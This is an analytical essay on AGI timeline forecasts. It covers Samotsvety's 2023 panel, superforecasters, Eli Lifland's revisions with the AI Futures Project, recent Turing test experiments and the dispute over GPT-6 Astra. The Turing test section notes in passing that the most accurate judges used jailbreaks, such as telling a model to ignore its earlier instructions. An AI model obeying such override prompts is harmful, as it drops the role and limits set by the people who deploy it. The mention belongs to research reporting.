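The forecasts deserve some weight because the forecasters have been unusually accurate on short-term questions and had thought hard about AI. But nobody has shown that this skill carries over to predicting AGI, and another panel of proven forecasters, asked a few months before the January 2023 round, thought AGI by 2030 very unlikely. Second-hand reports of the numbers can also mislead, because later writers have given the wrong definition of AGI and the wrong pooling method.

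### The group's own warnings

Samotsvety warned in the January 2023 update that its track record comes mostly from geopolitics and technology questions that resolve within 12 months. But the deadlines in its AGI questions were roughly 7, 27 and 77 years away.

Forecasters who answer a hundred short-term questions in a year find out how often their 80% forecasts come true and can adjust, but they can't practice this way on AGI. Short-term questions also usually have some relevant history, such as how often governments fall or bills pass. For AGI, the outside-view formulas that some Samotsvety members used give probabilities from about 5% to 23% for the 20 years from 2022. With that much disagreement about the base rate, skill at adjusting it helps less.

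Hadshar found limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage in technical fields such as AI, over long periods, or on events unlike anything in the past. Considering both sides of an argument and avoiding overconfidence presumably help with any question, but probably less than good scores on election forecasts would suggest. 80,000 Hours points out that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have already been wrong about how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow, which was much easier to predict than AGI.

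The update also warned that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part, and one reason for that interest is a belief that AGI is near. If the group had 16 members at the time, the number listed on its track-record page, half are missing from the results. If the other eight had given an average of 15% for AGI by 2030, the whole group's average would have been 23% instead of 31%.

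Interest in a subject also leads people to learn about it, so the members who didn't take part might have made worse forecasts. We can't separate the participants' knowledge of AI from their reasons for taking part. 80,000 Hours lists the group's knowledge of AI as a strength and its selection for people who think AI is "a big deal" as a weakness.

### Lifland's ranking of sources

In Samotsvety's September 2022 post, Lifland ranked the forecasts of existential risk from AI that he would give weight to, insofar as he deferred to other people at all:

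1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts.
3. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters.
4. Individual AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent much time on such forecasts.

He gave little weight to anything else. He admitted that he was biased about the order of the second and third. He was least sure where to rank the AI experts, who he thought might belong as high as second.

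The ranking is about risk, not dates, but his reasons mostly apply to both. Applied to dates, the ranking doesn't straightforwardly favour the group's later numbers. Epoch AI lists Cotra's own 2022 forecast for transformative AI as 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The 15% for 2030 is half what Samotsvety's forecasters gave in January 2023, although they were forecasting a different kind of AI.

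One reader was puzzled that Samotsvety gave AI takeover a 25% chance when a related Metaculus forecast was only 2–2.5%. Lifland referred the reader to his two objections to Metaculus. He thought the site encouraged users to make shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. The site also accepted forecasts from anyone who opened an account.

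Metaculus also published a version of its forecasts that gave more weight to users with better records. Lifland replied that this version was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one, with a log score on yes/no questions of 0.438 against 0.426, measured when the questions resolved (higher is better). That is a fair reason not to trust the weighted version much more, but it also counts against his objection to open membership, because it suggests that favouring the site's best forecasters improves accuracy only slightly.

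Another commenter defended the group by pointing to Lifland's results on Metaculus. Lifland was about as accurate as the community's combined forecast, even though he had answered enough questions to rank tenth on a leaderboard that rewards volume. The commenter expected that several forecasters of that quality would comfortably beat the community if they pooled their answers. This is plausible for the kinds of questions Metaculus has already scored.

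The dispute has little practical effect on the dates, because the Metaculus forecast for AGI nearly matched Samotsvety's. Anyone who dismisses Metaculus as shallow has to explain why Samotsvety's forecasters, who had done the reading, reached nearly the same dates. But the match isn't independent confirmation, since Samotsvety's forecasters could look up the Metaculus forecast.

Lifland also gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers. He thought most researchers had "incoherent and poor views" on the future of powerful AI because they didn't consider forecasting it part of their job. Later results support him. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so these answers are hard to reconcile. Researchers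 surveyed in 2022 had expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

A survey of people who work on language processing surprised Yagudin and moved him somewhat towards later AGI. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve every important practical problem in their field this century. Lifland acknowledged that other members might not share his view, and asked readers not to overestimate the precision of the group's estimates but to take them as "a few data points among many".

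### Are they better than superforecasters?

Lifland told a reader that he trusted Samotsvety over superforecasters in general, and especially on AI. Part of his evidence was the INFER leaderboard, where he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places and no superforecaster did better than them. He also described two occasions when he had said in advance that a pooled superforecaster prediction looked wrong.

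The first was about Ukraine. A few weeks before the 2022 invasion, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that Russia would not invade, while Lifland gave 55%. Their Brier score was 0.71 and his was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is the worst score. But he also thought Russia was more likely not to invade, and he noted that Metaculus's forecast had been close to his.

His other example was about the Delta variant of Covid. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new cases would rise above 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would rise above 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, though he still thought the 2% forecast had been "crazy low".

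One commenter, who was forecasting Covid heavily at the time, said the question had seemed extremely easy. About two weeks before Lifland raised his doubts, the commenter had been 98% confident that cases would exceed 100,000 in a day. The commenter therefore suspected that the example was unrepresentative, since anyone who looks only for obvious mistakes can find some even in an excellent group's record. A proper comparison would choose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

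Lifland agreed, but said such a comparison was hard to make because most superforecaster predictions are private. He would have liked a tournament between the two groups. He denied searching through many predictions for bad ones, saying he had looked at the superforecasters' public page on perhaps 25–50 days over several years, and that it showed only about five predictions at a time. He added that if the question had been easy, the superforecasters' mistake was worse. The commenter accepted this and suggested that the superforecasters might have lacked the detailed information about Britain's outbreak that had made the answer seem obvious.

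If the superforecasters' probabilities were accurate and the two questions were unrelated, the chance of both events happening was only about 2% (0.16 × 0.14), so these examples are better evidence than they first appear. This assumes Lifland had not forgotten any recorded disagreements in which he was wrong. A more serious problem is that in both cases he expected a more dramatic outcome than the superforecasters did. Someone who always expects dramatic outcomes would also have been right both times, and might expect AGI too soon.

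A superforecaster who joined the discussion strongly agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have no incentive to study every question in depth. This person placed individual superforecasters between Metaculus and an ideal group, and thought Samotsvety was close to the ideal, but admitted knowing little about how it worked. Samotsvety used a less sophisticated pooling method than Metaculus and Good Judgment, and was less diverse than either. The superforecaster thought these weaknesses mattered less than effort by forecasters whose probabilities were already reliable.

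The best reason to prefer Samotsvety's forecasts on AI is the effort the group has put into the subject. That reason is less persuasive against the tournament's superforecasters, who had spent months on it.

### A panel that disagreed

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, 12 weeks before Samotsvety's January meeting. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI existed. The table compares Samotsvety's averages with the median answers that Hadshar reports.

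| Panel | What it forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | A system that could pass the adversarial Turing test, interpreted "in spirit" | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Tournament superforecasters (27–32) | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament experts (12–15) | Bostrom affirms AGI | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among the experts (5) | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

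Samotsvety was forecasting only whether someone would develop a suitable system. The tournament question also required Bostrom to hear about the system, decide that it was AGI and say so. Two panels with identical expectations about AI should therefore have given different answers, especially for 2030, because a delay of two or three years could easily push the event past the deadline. A short delay hardly matters for 2100, and the superforecasters' forecast for that year was only six percentage points below Samotsvety's.

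The different targets can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though. On the tournament's question about an adversarial Turing test and some other tests, the median year by which superforecasters gave a 5% chance was 2035, so a typical superforecaster must have given 5% or less by 2030. The additional tests make this target harder than Samotsvety's, but it didn't require a public declaration by Bostrom.

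The best comparison, which uses the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, shows a real disagreement about AI. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of this kind of AGI by late 2042, while the superforecasters, in the survey that followed the tournament, gave only a 13% chance by 2070.

80,000 Hours notes that the tournament took place before ChatGPT came out. This may explain some of the difference from the January forecasts, but not the difference from the September survey, which also came before ChatGPT. Superforecasters were still answering the follow-up survey in February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release.

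There are good arguments for trusting either panel. The tournament had more forecasters, lasted four months, and required them to write down their reasons. It also rewarded accuracy through reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. This allows a question about 2100 to be scored without waiting until then, but a forecaster can score well by making the same mistake as the others.

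A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the two panels and noted that the forecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. The commenter's only point in Samotsvety's favour was a guess that its members had spent longer on the question and had more technical knowledge.

The superforecasters had put months of work into the subject, but their answers to the follow-up survey were also inconsistent and depended heavily on how a question was asked. Their median forecast was a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance of this happening by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. About 26% of them thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within 50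 years.

A reader who trusts the two panels equally could average their forecasts for 2030, taking 30% for Samotsvety and 3% for the superforecasters. The plain mean is about 17%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 10%. The choice of method makes a large difference here because the panels disagree so much, whereas it barely matters within Samotsvety's panel.

Waiting until 2030 may not settle much either. The panel that gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving by then gave a 97% chance that it wouldn't, while Samotsvety, at 30%, gave a 70% chance that it wouldn't. If AGI hasn't arrived, the odds should shift towards the first panel by a factor of only about 1.4. If it has, they would shift towards Samotsvety by a factor of ten.

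### What Epoch's weight means

The most favorable assessment of Samotsvety's forecasts came from Epoch AI's literature review. Eight staff members each divided a total weight of 1 among five judgment-based forecasts, based on how likely they thought each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem. Samotsvety averaged 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra 0.17, Karnofsky 0.12 and a 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08.

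The eight individual weights for Samotsvety ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, with an average of 0.40. Five people put it first, two preferred Cotra and one preferred Metaculus. The weights measure relative trust, so the average doesn't mean that Epoch's staff thought the forecast 40% likely to be correct. Epoch AI warned readers not to interpret the weights too literally.

The endorsement wasn't entirely independent. Samotsvety called Epoch's researchers "our colleagues", and Epoch thanked Yagudin for commenting on the review. Epoch said the weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus were high partly because most of the staff were familiar with both and had relatively high trust in their forecasting.

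It is also unclear which forecasts the staff were judging, because the review first came out before the January round. When Epoch AI added the new forecasts, it didn't say whether anyone had reconsidered the weights. The weights may therefore reflect what the staff thought of the September 2022 survey, or of the group in general.

The large weight on Samotsvety's forecasts had little effect on Epoch's combined forecast, because the other sources' forecasts were similar. If we leave Samotsvety out and recalculate from the review's rounded figures, the chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2050 falls from 57% to 55%, and the chance by 2030 falls by about three points.

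### Errors in later summaries

80,000 Hours quotes Samotsvety's forecast as about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, which comes from Epoch's fitted curves rather than the group's own averages. From this it infers a 25% chance by 2029. That is reasonable, since a straight line from the group's average year for a 10% chance to its average probability for 2030 also reaches 25% around 2029.

The 80,000 Hours summary table gives the wrong definition of AGI for two sets of forecasts. It describes the Metaculus target as a four-part definition that includes robotic manipulation, then lists "Same definition as above" for both the tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety. But Samotsvety asked about one test, interpreted loosely, and didn't mention robots. The tournament's question had four parts, but none involved robots. Hadshar states that that question included only some of the criteria in Metaculus'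 stricter AGI question.

The table implies that Samotsvety gave a 28% chance of AI with advanced robotic skills by 2030, which is a bolder forecast than the one it made. The table also gives the year by which each group put the chance of AGI at 25%, which is about 2029 for Samotsvety and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because both rows show the same definition, the whole 18-year gap seems to be a disagreement about the speed of AI progress, but some of it comes from differences between the questions.

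80,000 Hours also says that the group's 2023 estimates put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 ones, without mentioning that the definition had changed. It calls the forecasters "especially successful superforecasters", though only half the members hold the title of superforecaster.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, makes a different mistake by mixing up the two rounds. It pairs the trimming rule from the 2022 round with a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median around 2043, which come from Epoch's curves for all eight forecasters in the 2023 round.

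This makes almost no difference to the number, because trimming the 2023 answers would still give 30%. But the group published all eight answers for 2030, and none was extreme. A reader would wrongly think it had dropped the answers of its most optimistic and most sceptical members, and might then trust the figure as a cautious consensus or suspect that it hides extreme forecasts.

The report also says that Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's forecast the most "methodologically credible" of those based on judgment. Epoch had asked its staff how well calibrated the forecasters were likely to be, not how sound their method was. Epoch added that it did not necessarily endorse the conclusions of the forecasts its staff rated highest.

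Large language models wrote most of the report's text, and its human authors checked the facts and citations. They say the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts, which was among the faults they had to correct. The error involving the trimming rule and the 28% would have been easy to miss, because both are real and only their combination is wrong. The report also overstates Metaculus's role in the choice of Samotsvety's members. That error probably came from a human source, because the wording closely follows a sentence in Epoch's review.

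## What have the group's members forecast since?

Samotsvety has apparently published no pooled AGI forecast since January 2023. Lifland, who now works full time on AI forecasting, has kept a detailed public record of his own forecasts. His median date for AGI was 2050 in July 2022, 2031 in April 2025, 2035 by the end of 2025, and probably about 2033 in August 2026. It is unclear whether the rest of the panel's forecasts have changed in a similar way.

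### No third round

Samotsvety's home page in July 2026 mentions no AGI forecast newer than the group's 2023 one, which writers still cite. 80,000 Hours, for example, lists it alongside a Metaculus forecast from February 2026.

80,000 Hours adds that Lifland, whom it calls one of Samotsvety's leaders, later took part in a forecast that gave "superhuman coders" roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. That forecast came from a different organisation and is not a sequel to the 2023 round. It was about when AI will take over programming, which could happen years before AGI.

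### How Lifland's dates moved

That organisation is the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026, Lifland reviewed his and Kokotajlo's past statements and listed their medians in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives Lifland's medians, including two later updates.

| Date of forecast | Median year for AGI | Main reasons |
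|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Distrusted early dates from people who work on AI |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his team's forecasting model, and better AI scores than expected on research tasks |
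| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a replacement model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | The replacement model, adjusted by judgment |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| August 2026 | About early 2033 (inferred) | Little change, but the forecast now assumes the fastest feasible progress |

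The list has no entry for either Samotsvety round. His median fell by 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024, and both rounds took place in that period, so the list doesn't show what he thought when the group met in January 2023.

The definition also changed. In 2021 Lifland was forecasting transformative AI, and said his dates roughly matched those of Karnofsky, who gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. For recent forecasts, Lifland and his colleagues define AGI as "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the movement in the early rows could therefore come from the change in definition.

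Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Forecasters who use the evidence well shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, five moves in the same direction would happen about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that he was too slow to accept how fast AI was improving, and his comment about the two benchmarks supports the same conclusion.

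In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. By mid-2024, spending a lot of time around such people had helped make his own median forecast three years earlier. They may have had good arguments, but he couldn't remember exactly why he had changed his mind, either then or in January 2024. Samotsvety's members had worried about the same selection effect when they explained their 2023 forecasts.

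### Why automated coding comes before AGI

In their 2026 updates, Lifland and his colleagues first forecast a milestone called the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, whether or not it actually lays anyone off.

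An automated coder could still be a poor lawyer or manager, and people might still choose which experiments to run, so it would fall well short of TED-AI. The forecasters treat coding as the first step because an automated coder would speed up the research that leads to TED-AI. In April 2025 they used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, so forecasts for the two milestones aren't directly comparable.

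Lifland discussed the gap between automated coding and AGI in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. His median dates were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years.

Both can be true because, when distributions have long tails, adding their medians doesn't give the median of the total. In an invented example, the automated coder is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12 years, and the step from there to AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6. If the two are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13, 14 and 18 years. The median for the coder is 6 years and the median for the next step is 2, which add up to 8, but the median for AGI is 9. People who add Lifland's typical gap to his coder date will therefore get an earlier AGI date than his.

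### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of that year. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 and later concentrated on the accompanying forecasts. By then he ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

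When the story came out, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, both later than the 2027 in the title. He told AXRP that the team chose 2027 because almost everyone on it considered that one of the most likely single years, and because it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A forecaster's most likely year can be well before their median if they think AGI could also take much longer. For example, a hypothetical forecaster could give AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, a smaller chance in each year after that, and still a 50% chance of arriving after 2031.

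Two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. The model strongly influenced Lifland's forecast, but he chose 2030 because the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other approaches mostly gave later dates. He then added a year for the step from superhuman coder to AGI.

FutureSearch's team co-wrote the project's timelines forecast but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to its *AI 2027 Six Months Later*. FutureSearch also quotes Lifland from June 2025, when he put his median at roughly 2032 but gave AGI a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027.

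That last figure is close to Samotsvety's 2023 forecast. The panel's average forecast was 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030, and a straight line between them gives about 15% by 2027. Lifland's median was nine years earlier than the panel's average of 2041, so he disagreed with the panel much more about the 2030s than about the next two years. FutureSearch warned that it wasn't clear exactly which outcome he meant, and that uncertainty also weakens this comparison.

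### Why his dates moved later in 2025

Critics soon found problems in the model. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson had pointed out several, and that the blogger titotal had also made good points, some of which led to changes. Lifland still rejected titotal's broader argument that such forecasts have little value. The corrections contributed to the two-year move in July 2025.

The team then replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then.

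AI Futures Project reports that in January 2026 Lifland's date for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the new model's, while his date for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch before AGI too slow because it ignored the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His medians were early 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for AGI, about three years apart. His adjustments imply that the model put the two milestones about six years apart.

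His forecast also covered a wide range of dates. On AXRP, he gave the automated coder a 20% chance of arriving by about the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. He expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow considerably in the 2030s, so if AGI hadn't arrived by then, it could take much longer. He said the most likely year for AGI had hardly moved, even though his median had.

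For a time, the model's website displayed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported them as Kokotajlo's. Some also compared the most likely year from *AI 2027* with a median from the new model, which made the delay look longer than it was. The AI Futures Project later made Kokotajlo's estimates the default, which fixed the misattribution to him but made it easier to mistake his dates for Lifland's.

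### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. He also brought his median for AGI forward by about 1.5 years, which puts it around mid-2033.

The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it half the time. Lifland had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but he now thought it doubled every 4.5, which multiplies it by more than six in a year instead of about four and a half. AI Futures Project also cited the rapid spread of coding agents, and gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected to automate their own work soon.

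The AXRP interview came out in August 2026, but Lifland apparently recorded it before the April update. In it, he gives his January medians, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent development and says he might soon move his AGI forecast to 2034. By the time it was published, he therefore expected AGI sooner than the interview suggests.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published the newest update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, on 16 August 2026. It describes the team's dates as slightly earlier than in April. The forecasters had added two methods for predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

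The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, or uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u* today, the automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and each doubling takes *d* months, then the waiting time in months is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. He noted that Lifland thought the doubling time was longer. If it were 8 months, for example, the date would move to mid-2029.

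The answer also depends on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as close to a lower bound, while estimates from Anthropic employees averaged 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder in about April 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. A commenter made the more basic objection that an AI might make programmers twenty times faster and still achieve nothing without them, so forecasters should look for evidence that it can work alone. The formula doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that a large enough speed-up means people are no longer needed.

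All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates, so the agreement is less impressive in his case than in Kokotajlo's.

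Lifland's date for the automated coder was again later than the model's. In April 2025 the old model had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028 and he had said 2030. He now thought his own date looked closer to the truth. He allowed less for unknown errors this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress, but automating hardware research and production would speed up the step from coding to AGI.

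Judging from the comments on the update, Lifland's August median for AGI was roughly early 2033. One reader noted that Kokotajlo's median was less than 2.5 years away, which puts it before early 2029. Lifland replied that the gap between their medians was about the same as in January, when his was about four years later.

Lifland rightly called the persistent gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's "somewhat concerning". The two work together, use the same model and definition, and see much of the same evidence. If they still can't agree to within four years, it is not surprising that the medians of Samotsvety's eight forecasters ranged from 2034 to 2060.

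### Comparing Lifland with the 2023 panel

In January 2026, Lifland's median was 2035, which would have been in the earlier half of the 2023 panel's medians. In April, his median was about mid-2033, earlier than any of the panel's.

The definitions make this difference look smaller than it is. The panel's 2023 definition required AGI to match well-informed people who could consult experts, while Lifland's requires it to match the top experts at almost everything. A system that met his definition should also meet the 2023 one in spirit, and a weaker system might meet the 2023 one sooner. His median under the panel's definition would therefore presumably be earlier than 2033.

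The August forecast also has a condition that makes its dates earlier. They apply only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. Samotsvety's forecasters had included the chance of a slowdown and of a war over Taiwan in their probabilities. Suppose Lifland gives AGI a 50% chance by early 2033 under this condition, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. His overall probability of AGI by early 2033 would then be 40%, so his overall median would be later.

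Before August, the team hadn't been consistent about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that there would be no such delays. Lifland's earlier medians may therefore need the same correction, though nobody can tell how large it should be.

### What his forecasts say about the group

The rows in the 2023 table are anonymous, and Lifland may not have one, since Samotsvety thanked more people than it listed forecasts.

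Lifland's earlier forecasts aren't enough to identify him in the table. His 2021 forecast was close to Karnofsky's, as is F9's, but by July 2022 he had moved his median ten years earlier, to 2050. F8's median is also 2050, but F8 gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030, whereas Lifland had given it about 20% by 2036. If he changed his mind again in the following six months, he could be almost anyone in the table.

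Even if he is one of the eight, his revised forecast alone wouldn't move the group's average far. Replacing the latest median in the table, 2060, with 2033 would bring the average forward from 2041 to 2038. Replacing the earliest, 2034, would hardly change it. The average would be much earlier only if several other members had also moved their forecasts earlier.

Some of the other members have probably moved their forecasts too, because they saw the same advances in AI. But Lifland's public statements are poor evidence of how far the others moved, because a member who expects AGI in 2060 has much less reason to work on AI full time and publish regular updates. In Lifland's favour, he has published his moves towards later dates as openly as his moves towards earlier ones.

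Other members have written about AI without giving a date to compare with Lifland's. Sempere published a sceptical essay about existential risk from AI in early 2023, but someone can doubt the danger and still expect AGI soon. Later that year, Mann wrote a magazine forecast about whether AI would take tech jobs, and the answer in the headline was "not yet". That was a more cautious message than Lifland's, but it was about employment.

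## What do events up to late 2026 say about the forecasts?

Nobody has run the test that Samotsvety described in January 2023, so it is not clear whether AGI has arrived under that definition. By October 2026, chatbots had passed easier Turing tests and OpenAI's president believed his company had reached AGI, but the best systems probably still fell short of what the forecasters meant. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, their forecasts imply about a 22% chance of it by 2030. That figure does not account for progress in AI since January 2023.

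### Chatbots that pass for people

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known recent Turing tests, the first results of which circulated in 2025. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They took turns as the judge and as the person talking to the judge.

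Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't guessing. The newer models' success depended on a prompt to play an introverted young person who used slang. With a more basic instruction to convince the judge they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%.

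Five minutes is very short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, the researchers used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is scarcer in training data and differs a lot between formal and everyday use. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. Of these, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook ChatGPT for the human, and three were too unsure for their answers to count. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right.

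The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions and spent part of that time answering another player's questions. Only 33 judges gave a definite answer. Of these, 52% were right, with a margin of error from about 35% to 69%, so people like them might be able to spot the machine two times out of three.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model, failed a Turing test with no time limit, and suggested that other language models might fail too. The Finnish result counts against that suggestion, although the two experiments used different procedures.

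### How these tests compare with the 2023 definition

| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Samotsvety's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes | 30–100 minutes, about five questions | Not specified |
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Volunteers from a university database | People making a good-faith attempt to unmask the machine |
| Human competitors | Drawn from the same groups | Drawn from the same group | Top 5% for general and specialist knowledge |
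| Expert help for the humans | None provided | None provided | Yes |

In both experiments, each judge compared the machine with one human. The 2023 rule requires the machine to beat at least a third of the humans, so here it had to beat that one person, and at least half the judges had to choose it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 met this standard. LLaMa met it among the paid volunteers in the five-minute games but not among the students, who chose it 45% of the time.

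The Finnish result is harder to classify. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because the judges did no better than chance. The 2023 rule requires half the judges to choose the machine, and only 44% definitely did. The figure would have been 53% if all three unsure judges had leaned towards the machine.

Stronger human competitors would not necessarily make the test harder for a machine. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. A top-5% human with experts on call would know almost everything the machine does, so the judge would lose that clue. But such a person might be better at thinking of ways to prove they were human.

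Better judges would probably make the test harder to pass. Participants who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate, but none had been recruited as experts. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", prompts meant to make a model abandon its role, such as telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest using AI experts as judges, rewarding accuracy, and extending the conversations to an hour or more.

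Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", so a machine that failed such a test only because it reacted oddly to nonsense might still count as AGI. Fooling a stranger by using slang and making mistakes isn't much evidence of broad ability. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and is no longer about raw intelligence.

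### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

OpenAI claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

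The score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives 62.7% for its standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. The 99.9% comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. This harness is a fair test of what customers can get from Astra. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

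ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that the benchmark measures one specific part of AGI, and doubted that any single test could measure all of it.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research firm Forrester. Forrester thought Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also accused Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write one definition and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several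 of which Forrester considered closer to superintelligence.

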